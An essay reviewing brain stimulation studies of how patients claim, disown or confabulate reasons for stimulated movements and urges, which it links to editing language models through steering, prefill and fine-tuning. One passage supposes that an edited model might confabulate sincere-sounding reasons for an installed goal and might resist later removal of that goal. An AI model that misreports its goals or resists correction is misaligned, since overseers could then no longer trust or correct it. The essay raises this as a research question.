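# Self-Attribution of Stimulated Actions and Urges in Human Brain Studies, and What It Predicts for Edited AI Systems

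## What does it mean to own an action or an urge?

Self-attribution is saying or feeling that an action, an urge or a goal came from oneself. It is hard to study in everyday life because the person who claims an act has nearly always produced it. With electrical stimulation, a surgeon can cause a movement by passing current through a patient's brain, then ask the patient who did it. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, working in Montreal from the 1930s to the 1950s, made a patient's hand move this way, the patient would say that Penfield had done it. A patient of the physiologist José Delgado turned his head and body under stimulation as if searching the room, and explained, "I am looking for my slippers." According to Delgado's *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), the man took the movement to be spontaneous.

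Brain stimulation studies raise the question of why one patient attributes a stimulated action to the surgeon while another supplies a motive for it. Companies that build AI language models now face a similar question, because they put goals and dispositions into their models and want to know whether an edited model will treat a new goal as its own. We can't answer either question clearly until we know what "own" means.

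### Claiming, tracing and endorsing

A person who recognises a goal as her own may be doing any of three things. She may claim it by sincerely saying "I want this." She may know where it came from. Or she may endorse it after thinking it over.

Claiming an urge as one's own, knowing its cause and endorsing it usually go together, but they need not. For example, a man who is trying to give up smoking might watch a film in which everybody smokes and want a cigarette halfway through. He readily claims the craving as his own. If asked why he wants a cigarette, he says he has had a hard day, which is wrong if the film caused the craving. He also doesn't endorse the craving and would like to be rid of it. If he is told about the film's effect, he may correct his explanation and still want the cigarette just as much. Or he may stop trying to quit and endorse the craving while still being wrong about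 its cause.

Roskies (2015), in *Agency and intervention*, proposes eight questions for judging whether a treatment such as a brain implant has damaged a patient's agency. One asks whether the patient formed the intention in the normal way or whether the intervention "brutely caused" it. Others ask whether the patient endorses or identifies with the desires behind the act, and whether the patient experiences the act as voluntary. The rest concern capacities such as acting for reasons and holding back a response. Because a patient can pass on some questions and fail on others, Roskies argues that agency is neither all-or-nothing nor a single scale from less to more. How an intention arose is a separate question from whether the patient *knows* how it arose, and Penfield's patients differed from Delgado's in whether they knew.

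Roskies has a good argument that an act can be a patient's own even if an outside current caused it. She starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a neuroscientist monitors a man's brain and stands ready to step in if the man is about to decide the "wrong" way. If the neuroscientist steps in, most people judge that the man is not responsible for what follows, and they may attribute this to the interference itself. In a second version, the man's brain has a break in the circuit that carries his decisions into action. The neuroscientist detects the signal before the break and sends a pulse to the other side, and the man does what he had decided to do. This intervention is just as external as the first, but it restores his agency. Roskies concludes that we should look at how an intervention affects a person's capacities, because we learn little from the mere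 fact that one occurred.

Delgado reached the same point by questioning the philosopher Herbert Marcuse's idea that needs are "false" when outside interests impose them on a person. Delgado asked whether a child's needs are then false too, since parents and teachers put them there. He concluded that the self is nothing more than a rearrangement of borrowed material, which goes well beyond what his argument supports. A weaker claim is persuasive, though. Every want has causes outside the person who has it, so an outside source isn't enough to make a want foreign.

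### Agency, urges and false explanations

In *The Agent Brain*, Crivelli and Balconi (2017) define the *sense of agency* as the sense that I am generating an action and causing its effects. *Neurostimulation and Sense of Agency* adds the belief that the action is voluntary, purposeful and under my control. Researchers can ask people about this sense directly or measure it indirectly, through an effect called intentional binding. A volunteer presses a key, hears a tone a moment later, and judges from a fast-moving clock hand when each event happened. Volunteers who pressed the key on purpose tend to judge the two events closer together in time than they were.

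In healthy people, the sense of owning an action accompanies voluntary movement so smoothly that nobody notices it. Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce movement without this sense, depending on where the current is applied. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, patients may perceive a movement as imposed from outside when the current reaches the primary motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands towards the muscles. Stimulation of the supplementary and pre-supplementary motor areas, which lie further forward and help to prepare movements, can instead give patients an urge to move, or produce movements that they identify as their own.

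Self-attribution is broader than the sense of agency. It covers urges and goals as well as actions, and it can rest on inference. A woman who finds a shopping list in her own handwriting will say that she wrote it, even if she has no memory or feeling of having written it.

An *urge* is a felt pull towards an act that one may or may not perform, like the need to cough during a concert. Urges are difficult for any theory of ownership because nobody chooses them. The concertgoer will say that the urge is hers but that she didn't choose it. Researchers therefore have to word the question carefully when they ask patients whether a stimulated urge felt like their own.

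*Disowning* means reporting that an act or urge of one's own body came from elsewhere, or that one did not mean it. These are different reports, and a patient can say "I didn't mean to" without saying "You did that." People who hiccup, for example, don't mean to, but they don't usually think someone else caused it. Disowning can be correct, as it was when Penfield stimulated patients' brains and they said he had caused the resulting movements.

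*Confabulation* is a false explanation that the speaker gives sincerely. A liar doesn't confabulate, and neither does someone who says "I moved my hand" without giving a reason. To call an explanation a confabulation, we must know that it is false, which requires knowing the true cause. We seldom know it in ordinary life, but in a stimulation experiment the experimenter knows much of it, which is a large part of these studies' appeal. Some uncertainty remains, however. Delgado admitted that he could not tell whether the current had moved his patient, who then justified the movement, or had caused a hallucination, which then made the patient look around. In the second case, "I heard a noise" would be a fair description of why he turned, and he would be wrong only about where the noise came from.

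### How researchers intervene in a living brain

Direct electrical stimulation means passing current through electrodes on or in the brain. The American physician Robert Bartholow first tried it on a conscious patient in 1874, hurting her and probably hastening her death, according to *Electrodes That Stimulate the Brain Reveal the Roots of Conscious Experience*, by the neuroscientist Christof Koch in Scientific American. Penfield made the technique a practical surgical tool. Some people with epilepsy have an aura, a peculiar sensation that warns of a seizure. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* describes how Penfield opened the skull under local anaesthetic and touched one place after another with an electrode, looking for a spot that would bring on the patient's aura. He took such a spot to be diseased and removed it, unless it was too near a language area. During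 the search he also stimulated a great deal of normal cortex, and his patients told him what happened.

Patients could talk during brain surgery because the brain has no nerve endings for pain. With the scalp and skull numbed, a surgeon can cut, burn or freeze brain tissue without causing discomfort, as Delgado noted. Surgeons also want patients to talk, because if a patient who is naming pictures falls silent when the current comes on, the surgeon knows to leave that tissue alone. Krug, Salzman and Waddell (2015), in *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity*, point out that studying perception and thought by intervening in the brain requires a subject who can report the effects.

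The second setting for direct stimulation is epilepsy monitoring. Surgeons slide disk-shaped electrodes under the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, or push needle-like ones into the grey matter, and record until they find where the seizures begin. They remove the diseased tissue in a later operation. In the meantime, the patient has electrodes in place and can answer questions away from the operating table. A team under the Stanford neurologist Josef Parvizi built an atlas of stimulation effects this way, published in 2020, from more than 1,500 sites in 67 patients. By Scientific American's account, half to two thirds of the electrodes over visual and tactile areas produced some conscious perception, compared with at most one in five over the parts of the prefrontal cortex that deal with planning and other higher thought. More than half of all the sites produced nothing.

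The team also ran sham trials with no current, and patients felt nothing. This makes it less likely that patients were reporting sensations only because they thought the doctors expected them. The method is still imprecise, because a single electrode covers six to ten square millimetres and can alter the activity of a million or more nerve cells at once, in a pattern that no brain would produce by itself. Even so, a site that responds can be only millimetres from one that doesn't.

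Deep brain stimulation is a treatment that uses electrodes left in the brain. A surgeon implants them far below the surface and connects them to a power supply under the skin of the chest, which doctors can switch on and off wirelessly. US regulators approved the treatment for Parkinson's disease in 1997 and for limited use in obsessive-compulsive disorder in 2009. Roskies put the number of patients treated for Parkinson's disease and dystonia (a disorder of muscle control) at more than 100,000 by 2015. Nobody understands very well how it works, so doctors adjust the pulses and watch what the patient does. Sometimes the patient starts to gamble compulsively, or becomes manic or hypersexual, and these effects typically disappear when the current stops. A patient may live with altered wants for weeks before anyone adjusts the settings, so whether she endorses them becomes a practical question.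 She has time to decide whether she recognises herself in them, and some patients report feeling estranged from the person they have become.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) needs no surgery, so experimenters can use it on healthy volunteers. An electromagnet beside the scalp delivers a pulse that causes electrical activity in the cortex below. Depending on the strength, number and frequency of the pulses, TMS excites the area or briefly disrupts its function. Experimenters can only roughly estimate where the pulse has its greatest effect.

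The last procedure involves no stimulation. To stop seizures from spreading in some patients with epilepsy that drugs cannot control, surgeons cut part or all of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Speech usually depends on the left half, so an experimenter can give an instruction to the right half alone and then ask the patient why they acted. The left half usually produces the answer, though it never received the instruction.

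Apart from the TMS volunteers, nearly everyone studied in this literature is ill, because, as Krug and colleagues say, such experiments on people are possible only where there is a clinical need. Tissue near the source of a seizure may be abnormally excitable, and the current may set off a small seizure, which would explain some strange reports without showing how people ordinarily recognise their own acts. Many of the older papers also name only the lobe or fold stimulated and omit the strength of the current. Still, most of the tissue in these patients' brains is not diseased. Penfield's map of the body's surface, based on his patients, turned out to hold for healthy people too, and results from epilepsy patients often agree with brain scans of volunteers. It seems reasonable to trust the broad pattern but be wary of any single spectacular case.

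### How engineers edit a language model

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its lasting behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set by training. When the model runs, the weights turn the incoming text into activations, lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer and determine the next fragment. Engineers can intervene on the activations, the text or the weights. *Activation steering* changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. The engineer finds a vector *v* associated with some trait, often by averaging the model's activations on texts that show the trait and subtracting the average on texts that lack it. The engineer then replaces the activation *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + *αv*, where the number *α* sets the strength of the change. Steering with the vector of a known concept to test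 what the model reports about its own state is called *concept injection*. In *prefill*, someone else writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues as if it had written them. *Fine-tuning* is further training on selected examples. It changes the weights, and so the model's behaviour in every later conversation.

Whoever makes such an edit has to check whether it worked and whether it had unintended effects. The simplest test is to ask the model, but its answer may bear on any of the three senses of "own". If the model claims a goal and its behaviour matches the claim, the checker learns what it is likely to pursue. If it can tell where the goal came from, it might be able to flag tampering. Whether it endorses the goal on reflection may affect how it responds when engineers later try to remove the goal. A model that confabulated would be the most misleading, because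 it could give fluent, sincere-sounding reasons for a goal that someone else had just installed, and so falsely reassure the checker. It is unknown whether a language model has experiences, and hence whether it could have a sense of agency at all. But researchers can test what it says about its goals by making the edit themselves and comparing its answers with what they did.

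## When do people disown a movement?

Patients usually disown a movement when the current reaches the primary motor cortex. Penfield collected much of the early evidence, and in 1937 he and Edwin Boldrey published a survey of 126 patients he had operated on between 1928 and 1936. Because the patients were awake, they could describe each movement and touch, which Catani (2017) notes in *A little man of some importance* was an advantage over research on animals. Current on one side of the brain moved the opposite side of the body, and according to W. W. Norton these movements surprised the patients. One patient seemed to describe an involuntary twitch, saying that "those fingers and my thumb gave a jump".

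Delgado stimulated one man's left parietal cortex through implanted electrodes, and the man's right hand began to close, starting with the first two fingers. It stayed in a fist for the rest of the five-second stimulation. The man kept talking and wasn't afraid. He knew that his hand had moved involuntarily, but he mentioned that his arm felt "weak and dizzy" only when questioned. Delgado then warned him of another stimulation and asked him to keep his fingers straight. He couldn't, and remarked, "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will."

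This patient knew that a doctor controlled the current to the electrodes in his head. He could have worked out from this who was responsible for the fist, but it doesn't explain why he felt that he himself was not. The man who said he was looking for his slippers also had electrodes in his brain and Delgado beside him asking questions, but he took his movements to be his own.

Stimulating the motor cortex doesn't always make people disown the resulting movement. *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, which revises Penfield's map, describes other responses. Some people felt an urge to move while knowing they were still, some felt themselves move when nobody could detect a movement, and some moved but denied it. The paper attributes these responses to regions concerned with the goals of whole-body action, which lie among the regions that drive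 particular body parts. If so, an electrode on the "motor cortex" may sometimes reach tissue involved in intending. A patient who denies that her hand moved isn't disowning the movement in the sense used here, because she doesn't know it happened.

### Penfield's case for a separate mind

Penfield drew conclusions about the mind from his operations. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he wrote that he had struggled throughout his career to prove that the brain accounts for the mind, but by then he had come to believe that it doesn't.

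Penfield started from the fact that his patients stayed conscious and could observe the electrode's effects. Arthur Custance, a writer sympathetic to his conclusion, quotes Penfield's book at length in *The Mysterious Matter of Mind*. One patient, a young South African on the operating table in Montreal, was fully aware of the room while he also found himself laughing with his cousins on a farm at home. Penfield held that this man's mind was as independent of the response in his brain as the surgeon's own mind was. Movements seemed to fit the same pattern. In an endorsement of Custance's book, Lee Edward Travis says Penfield challenged patients to keep one hand still while he stimulated the motor cortex, and that they would grab the moving hand with the other and try to hold it down. Travis's account is secondhand and he shared Custance's views, but Delgado's patient also tried to resist.

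Penfield also noted that in all his operations, neither an electrode nor an epileptic discharge had ever made a patient decide or believe something. If the brain did everything that the mind does, he reasoned, he should have seen some sign of it. He compared the brain to a computer and the mind to its programmer, and concluded that a human being was easier to explain as two elements than as one. He didn't claim to have proved this. In *The electrode, the brain and the mind* (1972), a published lecture, he advised scientists to reserve judgment, and he accepted that a specific mechanism in the brain corresponds to the mind.

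Patients' disowning of stimulated movements does not support the dualist argument. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks and the patient disowns the kick, yet nobody treats this as evidence of a non-physical mind. Hallett (2007) argues in *Volitional Control of Movement* that starting a movement and perceiving it as willed are separate processes, and that experimenters can manipulate one without the other. An electrode on the motor cortex starts the movement without the usual preparation. If the brain registers whether that preparation took place, perhaps through a comparator that checks movements against predictions, a person could tell willed from unwilled movements by physical means alone. Critics of the dualist argument can therefore accept what the patients said. *We Really Are Sorry, But Your Soul is Still Dead*, a Discover blog post that opposes the argument, agrees that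 patients tend to experience the effects of such stimulation as external.

The struggling patient is no better as evidence, because the hand that did the gripping was also controlled by a motor cortex, the one on the other side of the brain. Delgado saw similar conflicts in cats. A current of 1.2 milliamperes slightly lifted the hind leg of a standing cat but had no effect while the cat was walking. When a cat was jumping off a table to reach food, even 1.5 milliamperes, which usually produced a clear movement, had no effect. At 2 milliamperes the leg bent in mid-air and the cat landed badly. Delgado concluded that the outcome depended on the relative strength of the two signals. His patient's remark about electricity and will describes the same kind of conflict, and we needn't suppose that either side of it was non-physical.

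Penfield never produced a decision by stimulating the brain. A neurosurgeon defending him in Mind Matters (2025) multiplies 1,100 operations by about 1,000 stimulations each to get 1.1 million stimulations, none of which evoked abstract thought. The estimate assumes two stimulations a minute for a whole eight-hour operation, though Penfield must have spent part of that time opening skulls and removing tissue. The true number was surely still large. But the critic whom the surgeon is answering had objected that every mental task uses a network of areas, which a single electrode could hardly activate. If that is right, the number of attempts doesn't matter. Penfield evoked complex memories in only about 5% of cases, and this isn't taken as evidence that most people's memories are stored outside their brains.

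Penfield had reasons to doubt that an electrode could reveal everything the brain does. After he removed a spot whose stimulation had revived a past scene, the patient could still remember the scene, so the memory must have been stored elsewhere. He also suspected that the current tended to suppress the normal activity of the cells beneath it. In *Neurology and the Soul*, Oliver Sacks (1990) traces Penfield's dualism to his picture of the brain as a passive recording machine. This is plausible, because a brain that only records would need something else to listen to the recording.

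Penfield's premise that stimulation never affects the will hasn't held up either. Surgeons have since made patients feel a will to move by stimulating other areas, and Haggard's review of the neuroscience of will, *Human volition*, names several regions that give rise to the experience of intending to act. Nobody can now use Penfield's premise to argue for a separate mind, but these findings don't refute dualism. Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, observes that experiments on conscious will are also open to a dualist interpretation.

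### Timing an action and its effect

What a patient says about a stimulated movement may depend on what she knows about the set-up as well as on what she feels. Intentional binding, the shift in the perceived times of an act and its effect, can be measured without asking anyone who caused the movement. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, asked nine healthy volunteers to watch a clock whose hand went round once every 2,560 milliseconds. In one condition, the volunteers pressed a key whenever they chose. In another, a TMS pulse over the motor cortex made the right hand twitch. In the sham condition, a pulse over the parietal cortex made an audible click but no movement. The volunteers then reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed the key, felt the twitch or heard the click.

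The experimenters repeated each condition with a tone 250 milliseconds after the event. In separate blocks of 40 trials, people judged either the time of the event or the time of the tone. The experimenters also measured each person's errors when the event or the tone came alone, and subtracted these from the errors in the paired trials to find how far the pairing had shifted the judgment. Positive numbers in the table mean the judgment shifted later. The change in the perceived gap is the tone's shift minus the event's shift.

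| Event before the tone | Shift of that event | Shift of the tone | Change in perceived gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press at a chosen time | +15 ms | −46 ms | −61 ms |
| Hand twitch caused by TMS | −27 ms | +31 ms | +58 ms |
| Click from sham TMS | −7 ms | −8 ms | −1 ms |

The real gap between movement and tone was 250 milliseconds. People judged it to be about 190 milliseconds after a willed press and about 310 after a twitch. The sham click had next to no effect, which makes it unlikely that hearing two events in a row was enough to distort people's timing. The difference between conditions was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the sample was only nine people, and each person's judgments varied from trial to trial by more than the average shifts.

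When the events came alone, volunteers placed their own key presses 6 milliseconds late on average and the TMS twitch 83 milliseconds late. Haggard and colleagues didn't test this difference, because a press and a twitch are physically so different. Still, it fits the conclusion of Ellaway, Prochazka and colleagues (2003), in *The sense of the movement elicited by transcranial magnetic stimulation*, that people feel a movement caused by TMS through their senses and not through an efference copy. An efference copy is an internal copy of a motor command, which the brain can use to predict the movement. When people move voluntarily, they report being aware of moving 80 to 90 milliseconds before their muscles become active. If Ellaway and colleagues are right, people learn of a TMS twitch only through signals from the limb, much as they would if somebody else had moved it.

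### Does binding measure agency?

Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific process for binding intentional acts to their effects. They also speculated that the wider perceived gap between a twitch and its effect might be the conscious side of "repudiating agency". If so, researchers could use a patient's clock readings to detect disowning, even if the patient never mentioned it.

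Causal inference could explain the same results. People may judge two events to be closer together in time whenever they think one caused the other, even if nobody intended either one. When volunteers pressed the key, they meant to press it and had good reason to think the press caused the tone. When their hands twitched, they had not meant to move and could easily have supposed that the machine caused both the twitch and the tone. Intention and apparent causation changed together in this experiment, so we can't tell which one shifted the reported clock times.

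A second experiment in the same paper gives some support to the causal explanation. Twelve students pressed a key at will and heard a tone 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds later. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, they judged the tone to come 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds earlier, respectively, than when they heard it alone. When the three delays came in random order, they judged it to come only 32 milliseconds earlier at the shortest delay, and slightly later at the longer ones. The students always chose when to press. The conditions differed in how soon and how predictably the tone followed, and people use these cues to judge whether one thing caused another. A defender of the agency explanation could reply that people also feel less responsible for an effect that comes late or unpredictably, so the experiment doesn't rule out either explanation.

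A useful test would keep the cause of a movement but remove the person's intention to move. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*. Their participant was a 27-year-old man who had injured his spinal cord eight years earlier and could not move his hands. Surgeons had implanted 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. When he tried to close his right hand, a computer detected the attempt and stimulated his arm muscles, which closed the hand. He held a ball, and squeezing it appeared to set off a tone 300 milliseconds later.

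The researchers could then remove one link at a time by stimulating the muscles when he intended nothing, detecting his intention without stimulating the muscles, or omitting the tone. After each trial he reported the clock position at the time of his intention, his movement or the tone. All his estimates were very early, by around half a second for movements and tones, so the differences between conditions matter more than the times themselves. He judged intended movements to be 526 milliseconds earlier than they were, and unintended ones 355 milliseconds earlier. When the computer withheld the movement, he judged his intention to be about 200 milliseconds earlier than when his hand closed. Noel and colleagues infer that the perceived times of an intention and the movement that follows it shift toward each other, as those of a key press and its tone do.

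The time at which he heard the tone didn't depend on whether he had intended the squeeze. If binding measured his agency over the tone, he should have heard it later without the intention. The causal explanation predicts no change, because the ball still seemed to produce the sound. This is weak evidence, though, because the tone showed hardly any binding even when intention, movement and tone were all present. In that condition he judged the tone to come 314 milliseconds after the movement, slightly more than the true 300, and Noel and colleagues report only a partial replication of the classic effect.

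Their recordings also bear on Penfield's argument. The signal that the computer read from the motor cortex climbed gradually before an intended movement but rose late and abruptly before an unintended one. The two signals differed from about 1,100 milliseconds before the hand moved, so the region that Penfield stimulated carries physical information about whether a movement was intended. This is a correlation, and we don't know whether the man's brain used that information when he judged his movements.

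We should be careful about generalising from him. He had used the device for more than five years, and Noel and colleagues warn that his brain may have adapted to it. He also had an impaired sense of the position of his fingers, so he may have had less sensory information than Haggard's volunteers when his hand closed involuntarily. In this experiment he reported times and was not asked who had closed his hand. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, which reanalyses the data, treats his timing judgments as an implicit measure of the sense of agency. It takes his explicit ratings of agency from a separate experiment, in which he moved on cue. To find out whether people disown the same movements whose perceived timing shifts, researchers would need a timing judgment and an agency rating for each movement.

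## Can stimulation create an urge to move?

Surgeons after Penfield have used electrodes to make patients feel that they want to move, or that they are about to, though Penfield himself never made a patient decide anything this way. *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation* (Fried, Katz and colleagues, 1991) described such urges in people with epilepsy that drugs couldn't control. The Yale team mapped the supplementary motor area in 13 patients before surgery. This area lies where the two hemispheres face each other, just in front of the strip that controls the foot.

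The surgeons slid flexible strips of steel contacts under the dura. Over several days, they passed current between neighbouring contacts for up to five seconds at a time while the patient named pictures on cards. They raised the current in steps of 0.5 or 1 mA, to at most 10 mA, and usually stopped raising it at a site once the patient visibly moved. They ignored any response that came with an afterdischarge, a burst of abnormal activity that continues after the current stops.

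Stimulation produced a response at 129 of 299 sites. At 81 sites, the patient visibly moved. At 15 sites, four patients felt an urge to make a movement or expected one to happen. At six sites, three patients felt a movement that nobody could see. One of them said, "I feel my arm is moving."

One woman reported urges at many sites along the left hemisphere. Each row of the table shows one pair of contacts, first at a current that gave her only a feeling and then at a slightly higher current.

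| Lower current | What she reported | Higher current | What her body did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mA | "Urge to move right leg inward" | 5 mA | The right shoulder rotated inward |
| 4 mA | A "need to do something with right hand" | 5 mA | The right arm made a "push away" movement |
| 5 mA | "Urge to move right thumb and index finger" | 5.5 mA | The right hand moved slightly, then the shoulder rotated inward |
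| 6 mA | A right hand movement "was about to occur" | 7 mA | The right elbow bent |

More current sometimes produced a different movement from the one she had felt an urge to make, and in the first row it moved a different limb. This counts against the idea that an urge is a faint version of the command that a stronger current sends to the muscles. At another site, she kept reporting urges to move her right arm as the current rose from 4 to 10 milliamperes, but the only visible movement was a slight bend of the elbow. Liljenström says that higher current made the corresponding muscles contract, and he takes this as a sign that the urge is part of real preparation for action. The urges matched the movements less closely than he suggests, but he may still be right, because a stronger current also reaches more tissue and could set off a neighbouring movement first.

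Later writers have also made the urges sound more forceful than the original paper does. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009), a National Geographic article, calls them strong and irrepressible, and *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* calls them uncontrollable. Fried and colleagues don't use the words "irrepressible" or "uncontrollable". Most of the urges they list came without visible movement, so the patients evidently felt them and stayed still. The paper describes no test of whether anyone could resist.

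The paper also doesn't say whether patients felt the urges were their own. The notes give phrases like "urge to move right arm", without "I" or "my". One woman felt her upper arm tensing as if she "was going to move it", which describes her as the one who would act. The woman in the table said a movement "was about to occur", which could also describe something involuntary, like a sneeze. Fried and colleagues didn't need this distinction to make their map.

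They knew of no earlier reports like these and suggested two reasons. The feelings often appear only in a narrow range of current, just below the level that moves the limb. A patient in surgery, who can tell that the doctors are watching for movements, may also not think a vague inclination worth mentioning.

### Wanting to move, and believing that one has

In 2009 the neuroscientist Michel Desmurget and his team published *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, a study of seven patients who were awake during surgery to remove brain tumours. According to *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the team stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, in three patients and the premotor cortex, further forward, in the other four.

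Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex gave patients a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left inferior parietal cortex made them want to move their lips and talk. In Discover's *found a part of the brain that makes you want to move*, a researcher asks a 76-year-old man, "Did you move?" and he answers, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." Yong reports that all the parietal patients used words such as "will", "desire" and "wanting to" without prompting.

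When the team raised the current, these patients believed that they had moved, although electrodes on their muscles picked up no activity. One man, who had felt a desire to lick his lips at the lower current, now said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" A 42-year-old man exclaimed, "My hand, my hand moved." His mistake was different because, unlike the first man, he did not say that he had made the movement himself. Neither man was confabulating in the sense used here, since neither offered an explanation.

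Conversely, when current made the premotor patients' mouths or limbs move, they firmly denied having moved. One man bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything, he said no. Stronger current produced larger movements, which the patients still didn't notice. Delgado's patient, by contrast, knew at once that his fist had closed.

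Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010), in *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, found the premotor result very surprising. Healthy people easily notice a single twitch caused by TMS, and the patients' moving muscles must have sent some signals back to their brains. They wondered whether the tumours, or perhaps sedatives, had reduced the patients' awareness, though they point out that the 2009 paper doesn't mention sedatives. Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, report that premotor current can remove awareness of voluntary actions too, which makes the earlier finding harder to dismiss as a quirk of four patients.

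Studies of brain damage support the idea that the parietal cortex is involved in noticing one's intentions. Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu (2010), in *Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness*, describe an experiment in which people pressed a button whenever they liked and reported when they first felt the desire to press it. Healthy people reported feeling the desire 239 milliseconds before the press, and people with parietal damage only about 50 milliseconds before. The people with damage could still act when they chose, but they seemed to become aware of their intention late. The parietal cortex also has other roles. When Desmurget, Richard and colleagues (2018), in *Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements*, stimulated a different part of it, patients' voluntary hand movements stopped.

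### How can someone feel a movement that didn't happen?

Carota and colleagues think we know we are moving mainly because the brain predicts the movement. When a person starts to move, the brain uses the outgoing command to predict the limb's position and speed. Signals from the limb take around 70 milliseconds to arrive and be processed, and the brain then compares them with the prediction. If somebody secretly blocked your hand just as you began to reach for a cup, you would believe for those 70 milliseconds that you were reaching. Then the expected signals would fail to arrive and you would notice that something was wrong.

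The paper supports this with the case of a woman who gets no sensory signals from her finger when she bends it. She knows she is moving but can't tell whether the movement is going as planned. The paper also describes a patient, paralysed on one side, whose doctor asked her to clap. She waved one hand in the air and insisted she was clapping. In cases like hers, the paper suggests, the brain still makes the prediction, but damage has destroyed the comparison that should correct it.

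Desmurget explained his patients' false movements in a similar way. According to Discover, he thought the stronger current had spread to areas that simulate how a movement would unfold. *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* also suggests that current spread to connected areas. This would explain why the illusion started, but not why it lasted. Christensen and colleagues say that Desmurget's team stimulated for four seconds at a time, far longer than 70 milliseconds, and that the patients' muscles were idle throughout. Their brains had plenty of time to register that nothing had moved. Perhaps the current disrupted the comparison as well as starting the prediction, which would have left these patients briefly like the woman who thought she was clapping. This is a guess, but without something like it, the theory predicts that the patients would have corrected themselves.

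Christensen and colleagues tested whether healthy people can feel a movement when no signals return from the limb. They inflated a tourniquet around the upper arm of ten volunteers, who after about half an hour could neither feel nor move the hand. The experimenters then held a magnetic coil over one brain area at a time and gave half-second trains of 11 pulses. The volunteers kept their eyes shut and rated the sensation of movement from 0 to 5, where 5 was the strength they had felt from a train over the motor cortex before the block.

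Before the block, pulses over the primary motor cortex and the dorsal premotor cortex both gave clear sensations of movement. With the arm numb, the sensation from the motor cortex fell significantly, while the premotor one hardly changed. Both remained stronger than the sensation from a control site over the posterior parietal cortex. The premotor sensation was weaker before the block, so it might have had less room to fall. To check this, the experimenters turned down the motor cortex pulses in a separate group of five until the two sensations were about equal. The motor cortex sensation still dropped under the block. A second experiment, in which a spinal injection numbed and paralysed the legs of six more volunteers, gave broadly the same results.

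Christensen and colleagues conclude that premotor stimulation produces a copy of the motor command, and that people perceive this copy as movement. Ellaway and colleagues had found no sign of such a copy when they stimulated the primary motor cortex. The two findings are compatible if the copy comes mainly from areas in front of the primary motor cortex. But electric current on the premotor cortex made Desmurget's patients move without feeling it, whereas magnetic pulses over the premotor cortex made people feel movement without moving. This difference might arise because a magnetic field spreads over a wider area than the current from a small electrode, or because Desmurget's patients had tumours.

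The experimenters asked the volunteers to rate how strongly they felt a movement but did not ask whether they had wanted to move, so the study provides little evidence about urges. Pulses over the supplementary motor area, where Fried and colleagues had elicited urges, produced no more sensation of movement than pulses over the control site. The experimenters acknowledge that the coil may not have stimulated that area effectively.

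### "I wanted to" and "my hand wanted to"

Unlike these experiments, a study in Sydney put an urge into conflict with something the person had decided. Rahman, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Precise Localization of the Grasping Action in the Mid-Cingulate Cortex*, studied 23 epilepsy patients with electrodes in the cingulate cortex, a long fold below the supplementary motor area. In five of them, current in one small region made the opposite hand grasp.

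The doctors touched the patient's palm or fingers, or held up a finger or a pen. During stimulation, the patient's hand closed on the object and didn't let go. When the doctors held the object out of reach, the patient sat up to get it. Without prompting, two of the five patients groped for the bedsheet or their own clothes, and grasped even when their arms were stretched out and touching nothing.

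The doctors then told patients not to grab the finger or pen. After repeated reminders, three patients managed to resist. They said they felt a persistent urge to take it, and their fingers and wrists made small irregular movements. When the doctors asked about these movements, the patients said that their "hand wanted to move" and that they had resisted it.

The man who felt a desire to move his tongue said that *he* had the desire, whereas the Sydney patients attributed the desire to the hand and described themselves as resisting it. In this report's terms, he claimed the urge and they came close to disowning it. This difference might suggest that parietal stimulation produces wants that feel like one's own, while stimulation further forward produces wants that feel foreign. *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* draws a similar distinction between "wanting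 to move" from the parietal cortex and an "urge" from the supplementary motor area, and suggests that the parietal feelings may arise at an earlier stage.

The evidence for that distinction is weak, because the patients' situations differed as well as their electrodes. The Sydney patients had agreed not to grab, and their fingers were twitching anyway when the doctors asked about it. "My hand wanted to" is a natural thing to say in that position. Nobody had told the tongue patient to keep his tongue still. If the surgeons had, and had kept the current on, he might have talked about his tongue in the same way. People trying to quit smoking regard their cravings as their own even while they resist them, so conflict alone doesn't make people disown an urge. But it gives them a reason to separate themselves from it, and only the Sydney patients had that reason.

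The patients' wording is also weak evidence of what they felt. Desmurget's patients presumably answered in French, in which *envie* can mean a wish or an urge. The Sydney paper gives one short phrase for three people, one of whom had extensive damage to the right hemisphere. Asked to comment on the 2009 results, Haggard said that how the frontal experience differs from the parietal one "is the next question". To answer it, someone would have to stimulate both areas in the same patients, with the same instructions and questions afterwards.

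The Sydney patients' urge visibly moved their fingers and even made some of them sit up. Desmurget's parietal patients never moved, so the only evidence that they wanted to is their own reports, and these same patients soon reported movements that hadn't happened.

### Could the patients tell a stimulated intention from their own?

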